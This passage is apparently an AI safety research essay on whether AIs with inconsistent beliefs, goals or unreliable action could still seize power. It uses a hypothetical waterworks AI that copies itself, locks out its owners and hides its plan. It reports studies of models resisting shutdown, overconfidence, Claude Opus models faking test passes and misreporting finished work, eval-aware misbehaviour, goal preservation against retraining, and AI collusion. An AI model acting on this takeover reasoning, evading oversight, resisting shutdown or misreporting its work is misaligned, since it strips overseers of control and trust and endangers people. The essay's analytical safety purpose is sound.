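Money-pump arguments are about waste, and an AI might waste a lot and still be able to take power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what an AI would need to take power in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), and revises his account in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). The earlier essay is about an AI that tries to take over the world, while the later one covers any "rogue" behaviour, meaning attempts to gain or keep power in problematic ways that nobody intended. The later essay groups the prerequisites under agency, motivation and incentives.

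| Group | Prerequisite | What the AI needs | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Agentic planning | The ability to search over plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out | Beliefs, goals and conduct |
| Agency | Planning-driven behaviour | Planning has to determine what it does in this particular case | Conduct |
| Agency | Adequate execution coherence | It carries out the plan it chose and does not abandon or undermine it for other priorities | Conduct, and goals if its priorities change |
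| Agency | Consideration of rogue options | Its search includes a rogue plan, so it must know enough to recognise paths to power and their benefits | Beliefs |
| Motivation | Consequentialism | It cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world | Goals |
| Motivation | Adequate time horizon | It cares about outcomes far enough ahead to gain power and use it | Goals |
| Incentives | Rogue behaviour is rational overall | Its best rogue option looks better to it than its best alternative | Goals and beliefs |

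In 2025, Carlsmith thought that existing AI agents already met several of these conditions, at least weakly, but he found it harder to tell whether they considered rogue plans. An AI's options depend partly on its own model of its abilities and surroundings, so it can't make use of an unlocked door it doesn't know about. An AI might also overlook a plan that it would have liked. Carlsmith compares this to a sociopath who feels no guilt but never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour. He worries about relying on such oversights, because people would be safe only as long as a superintelligent AI kept making them.

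Beliefs also affect whether a rogue plan looks worthwhile. The 2024 essay names five factors: how satisfied the AI would be with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how bad it would find a failed attempt, and how likely it thinks success is. Suppose the alternative is worth 2 to the AI, success is worth 10 after subtracting what it dislikes about the path, and failure is worth −10. If it gives success a probability *p*, it will prefer to try when

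10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 2, which means *p* > 0.6.

The essay assumes that the AI's view of its chances is fairly accurate.

### What competence reveals about a world model

An AI that is good at long tasks cannot be wrong about everything. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a precise version of this in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They describe an environment as a set of states, and a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state. If an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out those probabilities from its choices alone.

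The method is to make the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a valve jams with probability 0.3 each time a controller turns it. The engineers ask the controller to turn it ten times, and to commit in advance to getting either "at most two jams" or "more than two". The chance of more than two is 0.62, so a competent controller chooses that. If the engineers raise the threshold to three, the chance of at most three jams is 0.65, so the controller chooses "at most three" instead. Switching at this point shows that it is acting as if the probability of a jam were about 0.3.

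For a true probability *P*, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate, so its chance of achieving any goal made up of at most *n* sub-goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For the valve, with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.22 if the agent can handle 11 sub-goals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. An agent that usually fails still needs a good model if its goals have enough sub-goals. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound falls to 0.07 at 901 sub-goals.

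The bound is of little use for rare events. If the valve jammed once in a hundred turns, the bound for 101 sub-goals and a failure rate of 0.1 would be 0.015. That is more than the 0.01 probability of a jam, so the agent might not have learned that the valve jams at all.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only has to achieve goals with its next act. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always makes the best choice, its choices don't usefully narrow down how likely each act is to work. To free the valve in one move, a controller has to know that a hard turn works more often than a gentle one, but not whether it works nine times in ten or one time in ten. Goals with several steps can force it to compare one difficult act with a series of easier ones, which requires knowing how likely each is to work.

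The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that its probabilities never change. The agent must see exactly which state it is in, never choose at random, and be able to get from any state to any other. A takeover would break at least two of these assumptions, because people change their behaviour once they notice an attempt, and an AI that its owners have deleted cannot reach any other state. Also, the theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

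Richens and colleagues found that the method can work when an agent is less competent than the theorem requires. They trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot fully see their environment, provided that their failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes also points out that, for some of these goals, an agent can move at random after its first choice until it happens to reach the right states, because it loses nothing by being slow. The result might not hold if slowness were penalized, as it would be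 for an AI that had to take control before anyone noticed.

### Errors that matter to a plan

Suppose an AI runs a city's waterworks, and its owners decide to replace it. The AI plans to copy itself to another company's servers, lock the owners out of the control system, and keep the water flowing so that nobody investigates.

Many of the AI's beliefs could contradict each other without affecting this plan. Its probabilities for the 2028 election might add up to 105 per cent, as Gemini's did, but that would not help the owners stop it. An error about the plan also makes no difference if it does not change a decision. If the AI requires at least a 0.6 chance of success and the true chance is 0.7, it will go ahead whether it estimates the chance correctly or believes it is 0.9. Its incoherent forecasts of share prices would affect the plan only if it had to trade shares to pay for the servers.

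An AI's plan to take power could fail because the AI has false beliefs about its own situation. If it believes that nobody reads its logs, but an engineer reads them every morning, it will make its preparations where the engineer can see them. It could also be wrong about which actions it can take. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to stack three blocks. Even with a perfect model of what each action would do, the arm's planning program failed badly when it had wrong information about which actions were possible, particularly if it had little time to search for a plan.

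The AI also has to predict how people will react to what it does. If it expects its owners to follow the emergency manual, it will be unprepared for an engineer who unplugs a server because the pumps sound odd. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay lists some ways a violent takeover could fail: someone might expose the plan early, the AI might be caught recruiting allies, or it might lose the fight.

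Mistakes about cause and effect can stay hidden for a long time. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve any goal in a familiar environment without knowing which of two things that occur together causes the other. It may need to know if the environment changes. At the waterworks, if an engineer always arrives soon after an alarm sounds, the AI might silence the alarm to keep the engineer away. But the engineer will still come if a pressure gauge also sends a message to their phone.

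A fragmented world model could cause the same failures even if the AI had all the necessary information. It might mention the message to the phone when asked how the gauge works, but fail to use that knowledge when planning. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes how current agents' knowledge of the world is scattered across their prompts, weights, stored documents, tools and control software, which makes it hard to inspect and update. If the AI corrected a mistake in its stored documents, it might still act on the old version in its weights.

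Other errors only delay the AI. If it does not know when the engineers work, it can look up the rota. If it is bad at combining probabilities, it can run a program, which is how Gemini corrected its answer about the invented proteins. If it does not know how long a valve takes to close, it can close the valve and time it. Richens and colleagues expect agents in complicated environments to have to learn some things as they go, at whatever speed the environment allows. The AI can time a valve in seconds, but it could take a month to find out how a company's directors react to a missed report.

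The AI can correct an error in its beliefs only if it suspects the error and can check without revealing its intentions. For example, it cannot safely test how its owners would respond to a lockout by briefly locking them out.

A mistake can have no effect on a takeover, delay it or make it fail, depending on the AI's plan and on when the AI discovers the mistake. Suppose the AI's diagram of the plant swaps pumps 1 and 2. This does not matter if the takeover never involves those pumps, and the AI loses a minute if it tries one of them beforehand. If it discovers the mistake only while engineers are trying to get back in, it may already have shut down the pump it needed.

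### Would a takeover expose gaps that ordinary work hides?

An AI would have little chance to practise a real takeover, so an attempt might expose faults in its beliefs that never show in ordinary work. Detours exposed similar faults in the network trained on the shortest taxi routes.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Its theorems require only good average performance on a set of tasks, and they allow for agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment. If two situations look the same now but often call for opposite decisions, an agent that does well must remember which one it is in. But it need not distinguish two situations if the difference never matters for its tasks. The AI at the waterworks may treat "the engineer is on holiday" and "the engineer is working from home" as the same situation because the pumps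 need the same care in both, even though the difference could determine whether anyone notices a takeover.

Ordinary tasks can also hide errors about how likely something is. Nayebi proves that even perfect decisions on simple yes-or-no bets may not reveal the probabilities behind them. An agent that always bets on the likelier outcome will bet the same way whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.99. Yet a plan with ten independent steps will succeed about 90 per cent of the time if each step has a 0.99 chance of success, and only about 0.6 per cent of the time if each has a 0.6 chance.

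This argument is weaker for the technical parts of a takeover. Finding flaws in software, moving money and persuading people are also parts of legitimate jobs, so ordinary training can test the knowledge they require. Richens and colleagues' proof requires the agent to be competent at only a small set of simple goals. The agent's choices on those goals contain a model that is, in principle, enough to plan for any other goal in the same environment. An AI could therefore know enough for a takeover without having practised one.

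An AI could also take power without a complete picture of the world. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent needs only a partial world model to carry out a range of instructions, one that covers the actions that serve its purposes. In their robot tests, partial models did better than full ones because the planner wasted less effort on useless actions. Likewise, an AI planning a takeover would need accurate beliefs only about the things its plan depends on. If it had several routes to power and knew the gaps in its knowledge, it might choose the route it understood best.

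Novelty is a more serious problem for predicting people's reactions. Nobody has a record of how a government responds when an AI tries to seize control of it, and the people responding would be learning too. Looking up facts and running simulations would help the AI less here than with a software flaw, because the simulated officials could reflect the AI's mistakes. This is a reason to expect a first attempt to go wrong, but the AI may not realise that and may try anyway.

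### An AI that misjudges its chances

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured how well three models could judge their own chances of success on 100 difficult programming tasks, which typically required changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted the task, and other copies estimated the probability that it would succeed, using information from before, during or after the attempt.

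| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reviewing the finished work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

The models were also poor at predicting which attempts would succeed. When a successful attempt was paired with a failed one, GPT's advance estimates ranked the success higher 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Reviewing the finished work did not make the predictions more accurate. Claude's confidence fell during 97 per cent of its attempts, but it fell at least as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

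Newer models have since replaced these three, but overconfidence persists. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) tested models on tasks in a command-line terminal, and all of them overestimated their chances of success. GLM-5.2 overestimated by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on another, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Overconfidence may shrink as models improve, because Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident about short programming tasks. They found no such trend for GPT or Llama models. None of these studies asked them about their chances of taking power, so it is uncertain whether models would be overconfident about that too.

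Overconfidence could make a takeover more likely. An AI that needs a 0.6 chance of success before it will try might misjudge itself as Gemini did, estimating its chance at 0.77 when it is really 0.22. It would then try, and succeed 22 per cent of the time, whereas it would not try if it knew its true chance. An AI that underestimated itself would make the opposite mistake. If it estimated its chance at 0.5 when it was really 0.8, it would leave its owners in control.

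The 78 per cent of the overconfident AI's attempts that fail could still do great damage. At the waterworks, the AI might cut off the city's water or wreck the pumps while the engineers try to get back in. The owners would learn not to trust it, perhaps in time to replace it, but people might already have died.

An AI may also try to take power because it thinks failure has no consequences. *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports tests in which Google's Gemini reasoned that its environment was artificial. It often took the environment for a puzzle that it should solve by unconventional means, or for a simulation in which nothing mattered. This reasoning sometimes made it more likely to do things the testers considered undesirable. Gemini was right that the environments were artificial, but an AI could make the same judgement about a real waterworks. If it still valued success at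 10 and the alternative at 2, but valued failure at 0 because it expected no consequences, it would need only a 0.2 chance of success. It would therefore try even if it correctly estimated its chance at 0.22.

It is unclear how often models would mistake real use for a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, says research at OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic has shown that frontier models can tell tests from real use with high reliability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds the wider evidence on models' awareness of their situation mixed. A model may recognise a public test because it saw the questions in training, which would not help it recognise a real waterworks.

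## Could an AI with inconsistent goals still take power?

An AI with accurate beliefs about its chances of taking power will still leave its owners in control unless it wants something that power would help it get. This is the motivation in Carlsmith's list of prerequisites. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, almost any goal would provide this motivation, because resources, information and staying in operation are useful for most goals. Illustrations of the thesis usually involve an agent with one fixed goal, but real AI systems may have several goals at once, goals that change, copies that disagree, or circular preferences.

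### Power as a range of options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the thesis precisely. Each strategy available to an agent in a given position produces a probability distribution over final outcomes. The more of these distributions the agent can bring about, the more power it has. Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random to represent an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any utility function, and the agent must care about something. Power is a convergent goal if such an agent is more likely to choose a position with more power than one with less.

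Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and an AI must choose between two positions. In the first it can bring about A or B, and in the second it can bring about any of the three. There is a 1/3 chance that C is its favourite, in which case it chooses the second position. Otherwise both positions are equally good and it tosses a coin. The probability that it chooses the second position, which gives it more power, is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

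Some kinds of power are useful to every agent that has a goal. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and extra computers would raise an AI's chance of getting whichever one it aims for from 0.6 to 0.8, with the remaining probability split evenly between the other two. Whichever outcome the AI prefers, it will want the computers and take some risk to get them. If it values its favourite outcome at 1 and the others at 0, it will accept up to a 25 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

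Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an AI can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An AI that cares only about avoiding one outcome prefers the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An AI that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

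An AI's particular goals matter less as the power it could gain grows. An AI that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be in the best possible position whatever it wanted, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most agents will be tempted to seek such power unless they already expect a good outcome without it or seeking it has very large downsides. If future AIs instead live among many strong rivals, as people do now, he thinks the thesis that power is useful for most goals may be of little help in predicting their behavior.

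These results assume that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that its utilities will not change. An AI with inconsistent goals may break either assumption.

### From useful to catastrophic

Even if power is useful for many goals, many agents might not pursue it, and those that do might not seek enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that fears of a takeover require the stronger claim that many intelligent agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that the leading arguments do not establish this. Money would help with many of his own goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

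Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem counts the ways of reassigning rewards among the states an AI could reach, and shows that most of these reassignments favour keeping options open. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most reassignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the AI can only count sheep and can never leave. By the same count, most reassignments would favour entering Dreamland, and owners would have an easy way to get rid of a dangerous AI. If a clever AI would instead see that those states are all much the same, then the number of states also tells us little about how it would treat shutdown.

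Training also does not pick goals at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but that does not mean he could easily have grown up with the swapped values. Tarsney agrees he has not shown that real AIs' goals will be anything like random. He adds that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough to worry about.

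### Several goals at once

Suppose the AI at the waterworks has three goals: cheap water, clean water and little wear on the pumps. Suppose also that it values a unit of progress on each equally. It can spend today on its ordinary work and make 4 units of progress, or it can gain control of another company's data centre, which will later bring 10 units of progress on whatever it is then trying to do. It takes the data centre, because 10 is more than 4 however it divides the computers' time among its goals. All three goals give it a reason to take the data centre, even if they conflict over how to use it.

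A fourth goal could change this. If the AI also values respecting other people's property, and seizing the data centre sets that goal back by the equivalent of *c* units, it will take the data centre only if

10 − *c* > 4, which means *c* < 6.

Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. Forecasters therefore have to specify what the goals are and how much weight each has.

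The weight needed also depends on how much the AI would gain. If the data centre were worth 1,000 units, a setback of 6 would not stop the AI. Thorstad says one way misalignment could become catastrophic is if an AI values some goal so highly that achievable progress outweighs the harm of disempowering people. He doubts that language models will make mistakes on this scale, because they understand moral reasons well. When he told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it still refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research, though this is only a stated preference.

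A critic of Sohl-Dickstein's survey argued that a system with mixed motives can still pursue useful intermediate aims, and gave the US Congress as an example. The survey's raters had ranked Congress among the least coherent institutions, but the critic thought it would still pursue such aims effectively if it had the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. For instance, members who want warships and members who want hospitals both have a use for tax revenue.

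The example is better evidence about keeping power than about gaining it, because it assumes Congress already has vast power. A body that needs a new majority for every step might never finish a long plan that others resisted. Congress can also settle its disagreements by voting, and an AI with conflicting goals would need some equivalent procedure. Taking power also depends on ability. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that even an AI that had escaped its owners' control would have to out-compete humans to take over.

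Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, draws the opposite conclusion from the complexity of values. He argues that the convergence scenario cannot happen because real decisions involve so many interacting considerations that no physically possible computer could calculate a complete utility function. But people cannot calculate one either, and they still save money and raise armies. He also argues that language models get their goals from users' prompts and lack the drive for self-preservation that evolution gave to living things. This removes one source of power-seeking, but a model could still seek more computers because a user has given it a very large task.

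### A kludge that pushes one way

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) suggests that a jumble of motives can push a model in a consistent direction. It is one researcher's account of working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. The models often stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems in their work, and sometimes cheated without making that clear.

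In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran its tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the change. It described this as an "additive approach". When the researcher asked whether it had made the change, it admitted it had not. In another case, a script for setting up new machines printed errors, but the model reported the job was done. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. The researcher was pushing the models to their limits, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

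The explanation is more speculative. The researcher suspects that training rewarded work that looked good to its graders, and that the models now try to appear successful. On this account, most of this behaviour comes from a makeshift collection of motives and habits that did well in training, not from a single coherent aim. The researcher does not think the models are deliberately sabotaging the work.

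An AI's behaviour alone cannot show whether its goals are consistent. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* observes that people often conflate cheating for reward with the motives behind it, which could be one coherent aim or a kludge. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists both among the kinds of motivation that could produce the behaviour training favours most. For example, an AI pump controller might have learned to skip slow tests, call a broken sensor a "known limitation", and list every job it completed. It could have each of these habits without wanting to mislead anyone, but together they would make every shift look better than it was.

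Redwood Research then describes how this could lead to a takeover. Developers might train more capable models on longer real-world tasks, and the models might learn to tamper with whatever determines their later rewards. Eventually, taking control could be the most reliable way to secure those rewards. The evidence from Opus suggests that a kludge can bias many separate pieces of work in the same direction, but not that it can sustain a plan for months. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the researcher gave a 70 per cent chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year.

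### Goals that change

Now suppose the AI at the waterworks has only one goal today, and tomorrow's goal will be a random choice from the same three. The data centre will still bring 10 units of progress, but the chance that they will serve today's goal is only 1/3. By the standard of today's goal, the data centre is worth 10/3, or about 3.3 units. That is less than 4, so the AI works directly. If *q* is the chance that today's goal will govern how the AI uses the data centre, it takes the data centre only if

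10*q* > 4, which means *q* > 0.4.

The AI's choice therefore depends on how long the plan takes. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each day that a new goal permanently replaces the current one. The current goal has a 43 per cent chance of lasting eight days and a 39 per cent chance of lasting nine. The AI will take the data centre only if doing so pays off within eight days. It will wait longer for a larger prize. At 1,000 units, it needs only a 0.4 per cent chance that its goal will survive, so it will wait up to 52 days.

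The AI could also try to stop its goal from changing. If it could guarantee that it would still have today's goal tomorrow, the data centre would be worth 10 again, so it would give up to 6 units of progress for the guarantee. Partial success might be enough, since raising the chance of keeping the goal from 1/3 to 1/2 makes the data centre worth 5. Or the AI could let its goal change but program the data centre to pursue only the old one.

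*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists preserving one's goals among the convergent aims, because an agent's future versions will keep working towards its goal if they still share it. If the owners try to change an AI's goal by retraining it, preserving that goal means resisting them. The review also mentions an exception, in which an agent changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it.

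*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. The paper argues that an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. This is a good reason not to call the agent irrational for abandoning its goal. But an AI that foresees a change to its goal still has that goal, and preventing the change usually serves it.

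Change can also give an AI a dangerous goal it didn't have before. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AIs that mainly want to do well in training or on their current task. Many of them would be easy to satisfy and would have little reason to seize power. But during use, one copy might adopt an ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and spread the goal to other copies through shared memory. Redwood Research gives an example of a trait spreading this way, a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, but the rest of the scenario is speculation.

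An AI that often changes its goals would stop doing so once it adopted a goal that led it to resist further changes. If it had a 1 per cent chance each day of adopting such a goal, the chance that it would do so within a year would be 97 per cent. Its frequent changes of mind would therefore be only temporarily reassuring.

### Copies that disagree

Different prompts may give copies of one model different goals, but each copy can still work out that money, computers and staying in operation would help it achieve its goal. Some AI safety researchers conclude that the risk is about the same as from one AI with a lasting goal, because these intermediate aims recur in every conversation. Others reply that if a prompt can set a copy's goal, it can also set a rule that takes priority over that goal, such as never doing anything the makers would forbid if they understood it.

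A test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, gives some support to both sides. The researchers gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time, although their only task was to solve the problems. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent. A rule in the prompt can therefore prevent nearly all resistance, but its wording matters. Only the maths was at stake, so the test is weak evidence about what models would do for a larger prize.

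Copies that want the same resources also have to cooperate, or at least not get in each other's way. Tarsney notes that power is not always scarce. If everyone in a group of friends will accept any pizza topping that anyone suggests, each friend has complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and refuse to defer, one agent's power depends at least partly on the others' lack of it.

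Suppose three copies with different goals could seize the data centre together. If they shared it equally, each would get 3.3 units, which is less than the 4 it could make by working directly. Drawing lots for the whole data centre would also give each copy 3.3 units on average. Two copies would get 5 units each, so they would go ahead unless each had to use more than 1 unit to guard against the other. Disagreement between copies reduces the value of a resource in the same way as a goal that may change.

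Owners can make cooperation between AIs harder. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that collusion gets harder as AIs become more numerous and varied, and as more of them have opposing roles, such as auditors and competitors. Redwood Research expects that a copy that cared only about its own reward would readily report another copy to earn some. In the example with two copies, the owners would have to offer an informer more than 5 units. Relying on this is dangerous because other people or other AIs could get such a copy's help by offering the same reward.

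Rival AIs can still do better by joining forces. Say two AIs each value their own control of the world at 1, and value control by the other AI or by humans at 0. If they take over together and toss a coin for control, the agreement is worth 0.5 to each, whereas leaving humans in charge is worth 0. Each would refuse only if it could get more by siding with the humans or did not trust the other to honour the toss. If each instead valued the other's control at -1, the coin toss would be worth 0, and neither would gain by cooperating.

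AIs might not have to discuss such a plan. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares them to two criminals who agree to say they were at a café. If they know each other well enough, they will also give the same answer about what they ate, without rehearsing it. Copies of one model should be unusually good at predicting each other. But they may have read different documents and reasoned differently, and a copy that guesses wrong could expose itself by acting alone. Cooperation without communication is therefore a bigger worry with very capable AIs than with current ones.

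### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose the AI would rather use the data centre to make water cheap than to make it clean, rather make it clean than reduce wear on the pumps, and rather reduce wear than make water cheap. It prefers any of these to not having the data centre, so it will take the data centre. Its preferences are circular only about what to do afterwards. If each change of plan uses up 1 unit, the AI will have 4 units left after six changes, no more than it would have made by working directly. The company will still have lost its data centre, though the waste gives the AI a reason to become more consistent.

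Tarsney's proofs do not cover this AI, because no utility function can represent circular preferences. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) does not assume that an agent maximises anything. It considers any procedure whose choices depend on an adjustable setting. In one example, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The procedure has no preferences, but it chooses B on five of the six settings. The paper shows that if changing the setting can redirect a procedure towards a larger set of outcomes, most settings will lead there. Staying alive keeps more outcomes open than dying, so most settings favour staying alive. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the result holds for many ways of making decisions, from optimal choice to random choice.

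Circular preferences could fit this pattern if training can change which outcomes they favour, but a procedure that chose A under every setting would not fit it. Thorstad's objection to counting rewards also applies to counting settings, because developers do not choose a model's settings at random.

A cycle in an AI's preferences could protect its owners if having power is one of the options in the cycle. Suppose the AI prefers controlling the data centre to ordinary work, ordinary work to being shut down, and being shut down to controlling the data centre. It would leave its work to seize the data centre, but if the owners then offered to shut it down, it would accept. If it foresaw the offer, it would not seize the data centre, because it would end up shut down, which it likes less than working. This protection lasts only while the owners can still make the offer, and an AI that locked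 them out first could keep the data centre. Such a cycle may also be hard to find, since cycles were rare in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

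## Would unreliable action defeat a long plan?

An AI that wanted power and knew how to get it could still fail by making mistakes. Suppose the AI at the waterworks has a plan of 200 steps, from renting servers to locking out the engineers. Each step goes right 99 per cent of the time, and one slip ruins the plan. If the slips are independent, the probability that the whole plan works is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134. This probability is the same whether a slip comes from a belief–action gap, a passing change of goal or a misread gauge.

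Small improvements in reliability make the plan much more likely to succeed. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole plan succeeds 82 per cent of the time. The AI does equally well if it still errs on one step in a hundred but corrects nine in ten of its errors, because only one step in a thousand then fails permanently. Even without either improvement, the AI could repeat the plan, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.866¹⁰, or 76 per cent.

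| Plan of 200 steps | Chance of success | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% per step, no recovery | 13% | Every step is necessary, slips are independent, and any slip is fatal |
| 99.9% per step, no recovery | 82% | The same |
| 99% per step, nine slips in ten repaired | 82% | Slips are independent, and the AI notices most of them while it can still undo them |
| Ten tries at the first plan | 76% | The tries are independent, and a failure does not make the next try harder |

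The AI might also prevent slips by asking three copies of itself what to do at each step and following the majority. This would use the ensembling that Hägele and colleagues tested. If the copies err independently, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000 steps, and the plan works 94 per cent of the time.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Some steps are irreversible, and being good at recovery helps little if those are also the difficult ones. Suppose the AI cannot repair slips in 10 of the 200 steps, such as the lockout itself, but still repairs nine in ten slips in the other steps. Its chance of success is then 75 per cent. If those 10 steps are also harder and each succeeds only 90 per cent of the time, the chance drops to 29 per cent.

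Errors may also be correlated, which can help or hurt the AI. Suppose it makes no errors in nine plans out of ten, but in the tenth it misunderstands the control system and gets only 90 per cent of the steps right. Its average is still 99 per cent per step, but about 90 per cent of its plans succeed because the errors are concentrated in the remaining tenth.

Correlation between tries has the opposite effect. A 13 per cent success rate could mean that the AI always succeeds at 13 per cent of waterworks and never at the others. Ten tries at the same waterworks would then be no better than one. Copies of a model share some of their beliefs, so ten copies might all overlook the same alarm.

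Failures can also alert people. If half of the failed tries lead the owners to shut the AI down for good, its chance of succeeding within ten tries falls from 76 to 24 per cent. The AI could avoid some of this risk by having ten copies act at once, before anyone can respond to the first failure. But the copies would have to avoid interfering with each other, and any one of them could expose the others.

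### Agents that stray from the usual path

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studies how errors develop in real agents. It analyses about 7,000 recorded runs in which 22 models from 11 families each tried 108 tasks three times. The tasks involved software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops, and took about 20 rounds of tool use on average.

The repeated runs help to separate inability from unreliability. A model that succeeds at a task once must be able to do it, so inability doesn't explain its failures at the same task. Of the model-task pairs, 12.5 per cent succeeded all three times, 65 per cent failed all three times, and 22.5 per cent had mixed results. Lee treats mixed results as unreliability and consistent failure as a sign of inability. But three runs are too few to distinguish the two clearly. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success will fail three times in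 a row about half the time, so some of the apparent inability is probably unreliability too.

Lee then compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. For each task, he listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by the model's own family. His score for each run was the number of tools it shared with the list, divided by the total number of different tools in the run and the list. For example, if the list has five tools and a run uses four of them plus one other, its score is 4/6, or 0.67.

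In the mixed pairings, successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed ones. A difference of that size went with a chance of success about five percentage points higher. The difference was positive in ten of the eleven families and close to zero in DeepSeek, but it was statistically clear in only five.

Lee argues that agents fail by drifting off course gradually, not through a single early mistake. Halfway through a run, he could not reliably distinguish the scores of runs that would succeed from those that would fail. He could detect a small difference three-quarters of the way through, and it more than doubled by the end. This is good evidence against a decisive mistake in the first few moves, at least one that shows in the choice of tools. It is weaker evidence for steady drift, because the estimated difference hardly changed between the first quarter and the third. The late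 jump could also be partly a result of failure, since an agent may try unusual tools once it is stuck.

He also found that departures from the path came in clusters. Agents called a tool that was not on the list about 18 per cent of the time, and after such a call the next was 23 percentage points more likely to be off the list too. Lee concludes that drift reinforces itself. Some of the clustering may have a simpler cause, because an agent that decides once to use an unusual program and then opens five files with it makes five unusual calls.

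If slips cluster, more runs will avoid them entirely than the calculation for independent slips implies, but the runs that go wrong will be harder to rescue. Rescue was sometimes possible, and straying mattered less on longer tasks, which Lee thinks is because they offer more chances to correct course. He calculated that if, three-quarters of the way through, the third of runs that had strayed furthest were restarted, their success rate would rise from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. He has not tried this on new runs, and his comparison cannot rule out a hidden factor that made runs both stay on the path and succeed. Restarting also helps only if the abandoned attempt did no lasting harm, so it would not help an AI that had already locked out half of the engineers.

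The best model in these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed only 38.6 per cent of them. Newer models can work reliably for much longer.

### Time horizons

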